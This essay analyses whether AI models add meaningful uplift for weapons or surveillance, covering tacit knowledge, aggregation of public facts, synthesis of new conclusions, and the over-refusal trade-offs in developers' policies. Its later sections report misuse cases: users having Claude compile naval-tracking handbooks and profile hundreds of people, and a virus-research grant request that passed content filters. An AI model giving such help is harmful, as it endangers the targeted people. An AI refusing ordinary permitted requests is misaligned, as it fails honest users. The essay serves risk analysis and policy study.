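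People with some training may therefore gain the most, because they can spot a bad suggestion but still need the good ones. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, told the New York Times that an amateur could no more build a virus than take apart a Swiss watch and put it back together, but that he was worried about AI in the hands of experienced people. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks that people with advanced degrees in biology may be more likely than novices to get uplift. However, Joe Torres, who worked on a large controlled trial with novices, told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI most helps experienced laboratory workers or people who are simply very good at using AI.

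## The view that practical skill is the main barrier

A diagram wouldn't help an amateur much in reassembling Palacios's Swiss watch, because the job takes manual skill. Similarly, some scholars of weapons programmes think most dangerous projects fail because the people involved lack practical skill, a team that works and the right materials, none of which they can get from a public page or an AI model's answer. If they are right, it hardly matters whether AI adds to published text, because most of these projects don't fail for lack of text.

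### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

The argument depends on tacit knowledge, which Michael Polanyi summed up by saying that people know more than they can tell. In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and for a given lean, the curvature she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Cyclists all follow this rule though hardly any of them know it, and memorising it doesn't teach a person to ride.

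The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear case of this effect. By his account, he learned of Polanyi's idea from a referee after writing up the study, so he wasn't looking for an example of it. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser developed in Canada. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but the electric current then tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by sending pulses across the tube that were too short for an arc to form. It announced this "transversely excited atmospheric" laser in early 1970, after two years of secrecy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

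In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, by asking each one to name others. He checked the list in three other ways, including a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, and found none he had missed. He interviewed the scientists at all seven and later at five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. He could easily tell who had learned it by whether their laser worked.

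Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved someone moving for a longer period.

The written sources left out some ordinary details. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that a builder with only a circuit diagram naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Sometimes the instructions were misleading. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to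 be very precise, which defeated one group. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A chatbot is in much the same position, since it was trained on the particulars but has never built anything. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, though, and a model may have been trained on every laboratory's account, whereas those intermediaries had probably heard only one or two.

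Collins was careful about how far his result went. He chose a new experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he didn't claim that building the laser from print was impossible. Some of the gaps in the published accounts were also deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but one American group still telephoned the authors to check the tolerances before following it.

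The telephone calls complicate the argument, because a call carries only words. If calls helped, words could convey some of the missing knowledge, provided the learner could question someone who knew the answers. Collins's study doesn't show how much they could convey, since the groups that telephoned had generally visited as well.

### Which unwritten knowledge a model could supply

"Tacit" covers several different things, and a conversational model is better placed to supply some than others.

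Some knowledge is unwritten only because nobody bothered to write it down or because somebody chose to withhold it. The position of the capacitor could be described in one sentence. A model could supply that sentence if anyone had ever written it in a thesis or a forum. It might also work out the position from general electronics after prompting the builder for the length of the lead. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a visitor can't ask about a detail whose importance hasn't occurred to him. Relman complained that the chatbot he tested gave him information he hadn't asked for. But a model can't pass on what nobody has noticed. The Canadian laboratory discovered that one laser's success depended on a property of its transformer that everyone, including the people who built it, had thought insignificant.

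Other knowledge is a physical skill that people have to practise. Collins (2001) studied measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals that Russian scientists had made about twenty years before anyone in the West could repeat them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley retells the story in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. The sapphire hung from a greased thread, and the Russians greased theirs with oil from their own skin. Even after a Russian visitor had shown a British laboratory how to do it, the British needed about a year to match his results, because they had to learn how much oil was right. The trick can be described in one line, and a model that knew it could have told the British decades earlier, but they would still have needed to practise. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the demonstration also mattered because people keep trying after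 many failures if they have seen somebody succeed. Western scientists had previously suspected the Russians of making up their numbers.

A third sort is held by a team. Ouagrham-Gormley calls it communal knowledge, which a group builds up by working together and no single member has in full. Collins's later work goes further and places some tacit knowledge in society as a whole, according to a review by Taber (2013). A model might partly replace a missing colleague, since it can answer both a chemist's and an engineer's questions, and that could make a smaller team viable. It does much less for a team whose members distrust each other or hide their failures.

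### Weapons programmes with documents and money

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, concludes that having the relevant information and expertise doesn't guarantee success in making a biological weapon, which also depends on how a programme organises and manages its people. Clandestine programmes face greater difficulty because secrecy restricts the movement of knowledge. She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, along with the technicians and managers who worked beside them. These oral histories led her to think that most threat assessments focus on the wrong question, because they count materials, equipment and scientific information on the assumption that anyone who has all three can make a biological weapon.

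One of her Soviet cases resembles the laser study. An institute that had developed a weapon sent it to a second institute for production, with a sample and about 400 pages of documentation. The second institute tried for two years and failed. It then brought in the original developers, but even with them on site it needed three more years and ended up with a different weapon. At another Soviet facility, leading university virologists spent five years learning weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades.

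Smaller programmes did worse. In her 2014 book, Ouagrham-Gormley reports that Iraq spent over $80 million in the last five years of its programme and produced ineffective bombs. She told the podcast Hear This Idea that leaders of secret programmes divide the work so that nobody knows too much, which means a person with a problem can't find the colleague who has solved it. Leaders also promote people for loyalty, and at one point a dentist ran one of the facilities in South Africa's biological programme.

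The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a terrorist group. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls its programme in the 1990s the most extensive known by a non-state group. By Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the cult spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage. It had money and access to the scientific literature, but its staff lacked expertise in the agents they had chosen, and the cult punished failure, which encouraged people to report false results. Bleek adds that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. The barrier that stopped its biological programme did not stop its chemical one, and in 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

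Kathleen Vogel, who worked with Ouagrham-Gormley on the oral histories, examined civilian experiments that people had described as blueprints for terrorists. One was the synthesis of a virus in 2002, which alarmed commentators because the researchers had used information from the internet and materials anyone could buy. According to Ouagrham-Gormley's summary of Vogel's findings, the work depended on one manual task that universities routinely teach but that some members of the laboratory did much better than others. A visiting researcher from Belgium learned the task there in about a year but could not repeat it in his own laboratory after returning home, probably because of some local difference that nobody had measured.

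This work has persuaded people who had assumed the opposite. The infectious-disease physician Amesh Adalja used to tell audiences that biological weapons were fairly easy to make, though they required some tacit knowledge, and someone almost always asked why no large attack had happened. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) admits he had no satisfactory answer until he read Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

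The historical evidence has limits, though. A barrier can slow a large state without stopping it. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of the book, Lynn Eden notes that the Soviet Union, despite its inefficiency, produced "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria, a figure from a newspaper report about a defector's warnings. All of these programmes also ran before AI models existed. They are good evidence that documents are not enough, but weaker evidence about documents combined with an adviser who answers questions, because the one Soviet institute that got such advisers did eventually produce something.

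### Whether AI can put the unwritten into words

Brent and McKelvey reply, as the previous section described, that people can put much of this knowledge into words. The podcast's interviewer, Luca Righetti, who later worked on a laboratory trial with novices, put more specific versions of this argument to Ouagrham-Gormley. He asked whether she would worry about a tool that assessed visually whether the cells in a dish were healthy. He also suggested that scientists now keep detailed laboratory notebooks online, which record far more than an article's methods section, and that a model could learn from them.

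She did not think a machine could have the skill of judging cells, and said a human would always be needed somewhere in the process. Later evidence counts against that prediction. Models now outscore individual virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, though answering such questions is different from doing the work.

Her other arguments are stronger. She argued that information is useful only if the user can recognise that something has gone wrong, work out whether the tool or his own technique caused it, and adapt the advice to his laboratory. In George Mason University's (2024) summary, she holds that new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. The Belgian researcher's case supports her, because nobody had written down the difference between the two laboratories, and no model could have learned it from text. She wanted analysts to estimate how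 much a tool helps a given user, and agreed that even 10 per cent would be a lot. She did not claim that AI could never contribute to a weapon.

Video is a middle case because viewers can watch someone else's hands. According to Hindustan Times, novices in the laboratory trial that Righetti worked on named YouTube as their most useful resource, whether or not they had AI. So people can learn some hand skills from video, but the videos were already public and viewers didn't need a model to learn from them.

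Automation might remove the need for hands-on work altogether. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting in Washington where more than 50 specialists discussed AI and biology. It includes a paper whose author suggests that AI planning combined with laboratories that carry out experiments remotely could remove barriers that have kept amateurs out. The report itself advises policymakers not to assume that impressive text will work in practice, or that "today's bottlenecks will reliably hold in the future."

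### What follows for the availability test

The argument is easier to weigh if the chance of success has two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{has the text}) \times P(\text{carries it out} \mid \text{has the text})$$

As an invented example, suppose an AI model raises the first factor from 50 to 90 per cent. The uplift is 0.04 percentage points for a novice whose second factor is one in a thousand, and 8 points for a trained person whose second factor is one in five. So skill can be the main barrier for both, while text still helps the trained person a good deal. Even the novice's tiny uplift can matter if success would kill enough people.

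Where the second factor is close to zero, a public-availability test protects very little. The test blocks text that is hard to find, but a person who can't carry out a published protocol can't carry out a secret one either. A developer who dropped the test and answered more freely would therefore add little danger, while refusing published material as well would add little protection and turn away more honest users. The skill argument supports answering, but it gives no reason to treat public and unpublished text differently, which is the purpose of the test. Sanderford made an argument of this kind when she replied for Anthropic that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act. Anthropic nevertheless accepts some over-refusal on biology, which makes sense if it doubts that the second factor will stay small.

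The argument is also much weaker outside the laboratory. A malicious computer program is itself text, and using a working one takes far less skill than writing it. Even in biology, a user's practical skill is fixed only if nothing in the conversation can raise it. Searching public sources for an answer's content tests only whether the information is available, not whether the conversation raised the user's skill.

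## Whether collecting scattered facts in one place adds anything

The argument that practical skill is the main barrier is weakest when a person wants a fact. Someone looking for a stranger's home address needs no laboratory skills to use it. Aggregation, the gathering of scattered facts, often provides this kind of help. It also looks like the easiest kind of help to judge by a public-availability test, because every line of the answer has a public source.

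### Two things a collection can add

A collection lowers the cost of searching. Suppose the motorcycle owner's service sheet has twelve figures, each on a different web page, and she has a 90 per cent chance of finding any one of them in a weekend. If the searches are independent, her chance of finding all twelve is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

A developer who considered the figures one at a time would be right to think she could probably find each one, but she would finish the weekend with a complete sheet only about 28 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, and treating the searches as independent exaggerates the effect, because a person who is good at searching tends to find most things. She can also carry on next weekend. So a ready-made sheet mainly saves her time, which matters a great deal if she would otherwise have given up.

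A collection can also show a pattern that isn't visible in any single item. One old auction listing mentions a snapped cylinder-head bolt, which tells her nothing much. If she puts forty listings side by side, she may notice that the same bolt snapped on nine of the machines, all from one factory year. None of the sellers knew that. Whoever made the list added nothing to it, and she spotted the pattern herself. (If an AI model had pointed it out, that would be an inference, and so a case of synthesis.)

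### Practical obscurity

In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a dispute over criminal records, the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much effort searching takes. The FBI kept "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) obliges federal agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press used it to request the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family's company a state commission had linked to organised crime. They wanted only matters of public record, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in a collection of events that were already public.

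All nine justices sided with the government. The Court saw "a vast difference" between records that a person could find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The government used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that came from records being scattered. The Court noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events were public. It also reasoned that if the summaries had been freely available, nobody would have needed FOIA to get them.

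That last inference doesn't carry over well to AI models. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the requesters sued in 1979 and the case took ten years, which people wouldn't go through for something they could just look up. But people ask chatbots for things they could find in seconds, so a request to a chatbot is poor evidence that the answer was hard to find.

The Court also considered how people forget information that was once public. In an earlier case, the Air Force Academy had posted summaries of disciplinary cases on 40 squadron bulletin boards, mostly without names. The justices still worried about releasing the summaries years later, because many cadets who had seen them might never have identified the person involved or might have forgotten him.

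The 1989 ruling concerns what the government must hand over. It did not stop a reporter from visiting the courthouses, and the Court treated the constitutional questions about publishing public records as separate. Similarly, an AI developer whose model declines to compile a file does not stop the user from compiling it himself. The ruling did deprive journalists of a quick way to check Medico, whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman, though the Justice Department said it had no record of financial crimes by Medico.

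The legal scholar Daniel Solove treated aggregation as a privacy harm in its own right in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006). A single fact about a person usually tells a stranger little, he argued, but many facts together form a portrait. People expect limits on what others know about them, and the portrait exceeds those limits even if the person disclosed every fact willingly. It can also mislead, because the facts are taken out of context. Collecting the facts therefore reveals a pattern, and hardly anyone would have assembled it by hand.

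### Classifying a collection of unclassified facts

The rules on official secrets are narrower. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must itself meet the standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. Saving a foreign analyst the work of searching is therefore not enough to justify classifying a collection.

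A 1978 case shows that listing facts in order with their dates may be enough to reveal a pattern. The National Security Council refused to release a list of the titles of its policy studies. Many of the titles were unclassified, but the list gave them in order with their dates, and the Council said a foreign analyst could learn from it which issues worried the US government and how it reacted to events. The court agreed, but left the requester free to seek the unclassified titles in scrambled order.

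In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), Arvin Quist argued that officials should never classify a collection if every part is unclassified and the collector has added nothing of substance. Quist was a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee and wrote for the US Department of Energy. He reasoned that an adversary who can get the parts can also assemble them, so classifying the collection costs money, protects nothing, and makes the classification system less credible. In his view, if harmless-looking pieces together reveal a secret, at least one of them should have been classified from the start.

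Quist also made an arithmetical argument. An unclassified item does no damage when released, by definition, and any number of zeros adds up to zero. But for two items $a$ and $b$, the damage from releasing both is

$$D(a, b) = D(a) + D(b) + I(a, b)$$

where $I$ is whatever harm comes only from having both. The zeros settle the matter only if $I$ is also zero. Quist himself quoted a 1959 bulletin of the Atomic Energy Commission in which it isn't: each shipping record showed a trivial quantity of material, but enough of the records together showed a significant total. The Commission's solution was to classify enough of the records that nobody could assemble the total from the rest.

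That solution works for an agency that controls the records and sees the problem in time. An AI developer controls none of the pages its model draws on. Quist would presumably say that refusing to compile them is therefore futile, and he may well be right about the adversary he had in mind. He rejected an exception for collections that take "substantial effort" to produce, and mentioned that a guideline from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, had put that threshold at 15 person-years for technical data. A foreign intelligence service can do that much work in a year by assigning fifteen clerks, but one person would need fifteen years, so the labour involved can stop an individual even if it barely slows a state.

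Even people who accept that a collection can be secret find it hard to say when it becomes secret. Quist cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say what the classification should be for 23 silos, or for 498 or 499. The developer of a hosted model has the same difficulty with a user who asks for one item a day.

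### The mosaic theory

In national security law, the mosaic theory is the idea that harmless pieces of information can add up to a harmful picture. In *The Mosaic Theory* (2010), the civil-liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer observed that nobody disputes it as a description of the world, but that people usually use it to argue for something.

The standard criticism comes from David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Yale Law Journal, 2005). Pozen accepted the theory as essentially valid, but objected that federal agencies, which asserted it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001, applied it in ways that nobody could prove wrong. An agency can refuse to release a document by saying that an enemy might combine it with others. The agency can't say what the combination would reveal without revealing it, and it needn't show that anyone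 has the other documents. A judge therefore has nothing to check, and since any document might complete such a combination, the theory can justify withholding anything. Pozen wanted judges to examine these claims more closely.

Quist describes a case in which a newspaper reporter asked for the readiness ratings of the US Army's 168 major combat units. Under the Army's own regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified, but the Army refused the request and immediately changed the regulation. The trial judge ordered the ratings released, partly because different people could have asked for them one at a time. In 1982 an appeals court instead accepted sworn statements from generals that the information had always been secret and that the full set was especially sensitive. The generals may have been right about the full set, since an enemy would plainly learn more from it than from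 one rating, but the court relied heavily on the Army's word.

An AI developer could make the same mistake, and no judge reviews a chatbot's refusals. Photo captions, bus timetables and weather records could all help somebody plan an attack, so a model that refused to provide anything that might be part of a harmful collection would refuse nearly everything. The developer can avoid this by requiring a specific reason for each refusal, such as a pattern the collection would reveal or a kind of person who could not have gathered it without help. Neither reason applies to the motorcycle sheet or to most requests for a list.

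### Personal data in OpenAI's rulebook

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec keeps the rule from its first draft that the assistant must not give out private information even if it is publicly available, and no user or outside developer can override it. One example is a request for data on a company's employees. In the answer marked as a violation, the assistant plans to take names from professional networking sites, guess email addresses and look up homes on a city's public property map. Apart from the guessing, much of this plan is collecting information from public sources in one place.

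OpenAI doesn't object to aggregation itself. In another example, the assistant correctly lists estate agents in a Texas town with their contact details. The two examples are treated differently because the people listed expect different amounts of privacy, regardless of whether the facts are public.

For personal data, then, OpenAI rejects the reasoning it used in 2026 to defend ChatGPT's answers to the Florida gunman, that the information could be found across public sources. The tension also exists inside the Spec, because its exception for documents the user has pasted in covers private information too. The two rules can be reconciled if the uplift is close to zero only when the user already has the document, and not when they could merely find its contents somewhere. But that distinction applies to information about weapons as much as to home addresses.

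OpenAI could reply that refusing to give out a stranger's home address affects fewer honest people than refusing to answer chemistry questions. That is a good reason to draw the line in different places, but it has no bearing on how much the AI's help adds.

### Handbooks on naval forces

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case in which nearly all the raw material was public. A user whom the company linked to Iran had Claude help build a program that compiled handbooks for identifying and tracking US naval forces in the region. The handbooks included a list of US personnel, taken from the captions of public military photographs, and the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast through their transponders. They also included scripts for querying commercial satellite imagery, a list of public websites that exposed naval movements, and a catalogue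 of known weaknesses in the types of equipment used on ships.

An adversary learns almost nothing from a caption naming one sailor, as its publisher presumably assumed, but can learn who serves where from thousands of them. The transponder identifiers are also more useful alongside a list of websites that show where ships are. Collecting these facts therefore probably revealed a pattern and saved a lot of work, and the program could be run again when the information went out of date. The user also wanted recommendations about targets, which goes beyond collecting facts.

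How much Claude added is unclear. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, and says it looks at speed, scale and depth, but it gives no estimate for this case. It doesn't say how long the work would have taken by hand, or whether anyone used the handbooks. A user working for a state might have had analysts who could do the same job in a few weeks. Anthropic, which banned the user and passed what it had learned to government authorities, is also the only source for the account.

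Quist would have the navy stop publishing the captions. That might help with next year's photographs, but copies of the old ones are already all over the web.

### When the saving changes who can act

Another user in Anthropic's report, based in China, described himself as a defence intelligence writer leading a team of three. He had Claude help with briefings on directed-energy weapons, drawing on more than a dozen open-source and commercial databases, and one of the reports ran to 23 pages. If his description was accurate, his team could have collected the same material without AI, and Claude mainly saved them time. Aggregation usually has this effect on work that somebody is already paid to do, saving anywhere from an afternoon to a few months of half-days.

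The effort saved matters more when the person would not otherwise have done the work. This is more likely when the facts are many and scattered, when they go out of date quickly, when the collection is useless until it is nearly complete, or when the person wants many collections. Anthropic reports that a separate user linked to Iran ran an automated system that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora from open sources, starting from an existing list of targets. A patient researcher might compile one such profile in four hours, so AI help with a single profile seems to add little. Three hundred profiles would take about thirty working weeks, and many people who would never spend that long would leave a program running overnight.

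## Whether combining public facts into a procedure adds anything

Profiling three hundred people takes a lot of reading, but nearly every line in the profiles was already public. Synthesis gives the user something nobody has published. The motorcycle owner's AI model gave her a new conclusion about the fuel-level setting for her carburettor and a repair plan that put ordinary jobs in a new order.

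### Conclusions that no source states

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, coined the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published research but that nobody has drawn in print. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the usual pattern. Suppose that A is something in a person's diet, B is a change in the blood and C is a disease. One group publishes evidence that A causes B, and another publishes evidence that B eases C. Anyone who read both would suspect that A eases C. But if the two groups work in different specialties, they might not cite each other, and no third author might ever cite them together. The link from A to C would then remain unknown, even though anyone with a good library could derive it.

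Swanson and Smalheiser used the word "unknown" carefully. They could search only the printed record, so they couldn't rule out that some doctor had thought of a link and never published it.

Swanson's best-known case concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood stops flowing to the fingers, typically in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for this kind of search, he started with articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched for articles on those properties of blood, leaving out any whose title mentioned Raynaud's. Some of these articles showed that eating fish oil makes blood less thick and red cells more flexible. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), Swanson brought together 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood and 34 on how similar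 changes might help Raynaud's patients. Together they suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil, which nobody had proposed.

Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested that treatment and reported the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. They then exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood kept flowing to a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without any other disease, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in five of eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease did not benefit.

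Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the trial as support for his method. The trial does support it, but it was small, and nothing in his reasoning suggested that fish oil would help only one form of the disease. The doctors also said they chose fish oil partly because it helps blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply, so they may have had the idea without reading Swanson. In that case, he was ahead of them by a couple of years at most.

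Chains like this can also mislead. In another of Swanson and Smalheiser's examples, studies of patients suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, while an indirect chain suggested that it could worsen patients' thinking. Both could be true, because a drug can affect a disease through more than one B. Swanson and Smalheiser said they aimed only to point out a link from A to C that might be worth investigating, not to prove it.

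### Choosing among possible connections

The hard part is knowing which articles to put together. With $n$ articles, the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The medical database that Swanson and Smalheiser used had 8 million records in 1996, or about 32 trillion possible pairs of records. Their software compared the titles in two sets of articles and listed the words that both sets shared, leaving out about 5,000 common words. A person still had to pick out the promising words, which Swanson and Smalheiser said took a high level of expertise in the subject. They described seven examples in ten years.

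A simple automatic ranking does much worse. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, researchers ranked possible partners for Raynaud's by how many intermediate links they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th, lower than the researchers expected. Testing the candidates one at a time in that order, with a 17-week trial for each, would take more than 330 years to reach fish oil. Magnesium, which Swanson had correctly connected with migraine, came 166th on the migraine list.

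Others have repeated Swanson's discovery with better tools, starting with Gordon and Lindsay (1996) in *Toward discovery support systems*. But Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, notes that developers nearly always evaluated their systems by checking whether they could reproduce Swanson's early results. Such tests show that a program can find a link its developers already know about, but they give much less information about how many false links a user would have to check to find a new true one.

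Bekhuis also lists viruses as weapons among the subjects on which Swanson found overlooked connections, so the method isn't limited to helpful discoveries. Testing whether information is already public works badly for such connections. In 1985, a developer who searched for the claim that fish oil helps Raynaud's patients would have found nothing and concluded that the answer wasn't public, even though a search for the facts behind the claim could have found all of them in a medical library.

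### Models that join scattered evidence

*Connecting the Dots* (Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can draw a conclusion from evidence scattered through its training data. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model extra training on documents that stated only the distances between known cities and one city identified by a code number. The model could then identify the coded city as Paris, without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. If a developer removes a dangerous fact from a model's training data, the model might therefore still infer it from hints in other documents.

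The models of the time were unreliable at this, especially smaller models faced with complicated patterns. The test was also easier than Swanson's problem, because the researchers had made sure that all the distances matched one city, which the model already knew. Published research, by contrast, contains errors and contradictions, and nobody can say in advance whether there is anything to find.

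People now also use models to draw conclusions from material they find by searching. The Chinese defence writer in Anthropic's September 2026 report had a team that collected material on directed-energy weapons. He also wanted to know exactly which device a foreign weapon contained and who supplied it. The supply chain had been deliberately hidden, so he had Claude help him weigh the candidates, give each a probability and revise the estimates. If he identified the right supplier, the help went well beyond collecting facts. Anthropic doesn't say whether he did, and a precise probability can make a wrong guess look convincing.

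### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known test of whether people can turn published material into a working plan is the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one from published sources alone. A third joined them the next year, and one of the original two later left. The laboratory wanted to know how hard the task would be for the next country that wanted a bomb, and "Nth" stood for that unknown country.

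The laboratory strictly isolated the physicists, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents. They could get computer support, but could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, in case a raised eyebrow told them they had gone wrong. The laboratory was right to take this precaution, since even that much expert feedback can save months, and a chatbot that comments on a user's plan gives far more.

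The physicists finished in 1967, after about three years instead of the planned one, and believed their design was credible without a test. The State Department described the design as workable in a notice. Dobson, one of the physicists, later recalled that a senior colleague, James Frank, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that anyone outside the government can know whether the design would have worked. Censors removed most of the report, but some of Livermore's critique survives. The lab's reviewers ran detailed calculations with software the physicists didn't have, got different numbers, and thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. Wellerstein guesses that the bomb would have produced a small explosion, if any. The public evidence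 therefore supports only the conclusion that able people could produce a plausible design from open sources without being able to tell how good it was.

The physicists also chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was a more interesting problem. The reviewers remarked that the government of an Nth country might have cared more about quick results. Both approaches were in the open literature, but knowing which one to choose for a given purpose is a separate skill from finding them.

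The experiment also gives a baseline without AI. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the work, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. For physicists that good, a modern model would mainly have saved time.

The design took about three person-years and was still only a document. Livermore estimated that the plant to produce the bomb's material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. A model that produced a flawless design in an afternoon would have removed only a tiny part of the programme's work, though that share would be different for a weapon that needs no expensive plant.

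American law treated whatever the physicists wrote about the design as secret from the moment they wrote it, although everything they had read was public. When officials released the report, they withheld the list of published sources. Each book on the list was freely available, but a reader with the list would have known which of many thousands of publications to read, and finding those was a large part of the work.

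### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 the US government went to court over the same question. Howard Morland had written an article about the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*, and the magazine said the article's contents were already public and available to "any diligent seeker". As Judge Warren recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the government claimed the right to censor even public information if it became gravely dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". It also claimed that part of the article had never appeared anywhere.

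Warren sided with the government and temporarily stopped publication. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, so he didn't have to decide whether a combination of purely public facts could be secret. But he thought that Morland's skill mattered even where the facts were public, because Morland had to recognise which information was relevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses. He mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which very few of the magazine's readers could have done.

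Warren asked whether the article was a do-it-yourself guide and answered "Probably not", because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of resourceful scientists. He worried instead that it could help a medium-sized country that already had these build one sooner, by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had overlooked an apparently elementary point about chain reactions, and nobody noticed for about a year.

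According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, other newspapers then published the information, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. No higher court ruled on the synthesis argument. The outcome doesn't show whether Warren was right about the danger, since a country that had used the article would probably not have announced it.

### Laboratory protocols

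A laboratory protocol is a written, step-by-step procedure for an experiment. Writing one often means combining steps from several published papers, so it is a natural test of combining public information. Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said the main models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

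The result is striking as evidence of what models can write, but as reported it doesn't measure uplift, because it includes no comparison with what a biologist could have put together from journals. It also doesn't show how often people who followed the protocols would succeed. Hindustan Times adds that no publicly disclosed experiment had yet shown whether AI can help someone make a real disease-causing virus or bacterium.

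According to the same article, Anthropic found that experts with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster on complex virology protocols, and wrote better ones, than experts who had only the internet. But every protocol contained critical errors that would have made a real experiment fail.

Both results can hold at once, because one bad step can ruin a procedure. Suppose an expert using the internet makes six serious mistakes in a protocol and an expert using a model makes two. An evaluator who scores the protocols would report a large uplift, while one who counts only successful experiments would report none, since both protocols fail. The difference matters later if the expert can find and correct two mistakes but not six.

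The trial therefore doesn't rule out that AI brings experts closer to success, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. It provides almost no evidence about novices.

### A grant application and a research plan

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes working scientists who used Claude to plan research. The company doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. All of them used Claude through hidden channels or from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't name their institutions, so nobody outside the company can check its account.

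A customer of a service that resold access to Claude had Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application was for research at a state-associated laboratory on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and the contingency plans, so it both drew a conclusion and put steps in order. Anthropic's filters let the request through because the research aimed to weaken a virus, but the company notes that the same knowledge could help someone trying to strengthen one.

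An hour is very fast for an application that might take a scientist weeks. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the hypothesis was new or correct, whether anyone funded the application, or whether the customer could have written it alone. Someone with access to that laboratory quite possibly could have. Even a persuasive application doesn't show that the experiment would succeed, because reviewers judge whether a plan is sensible, and sensible plans often fail in the laboratory.

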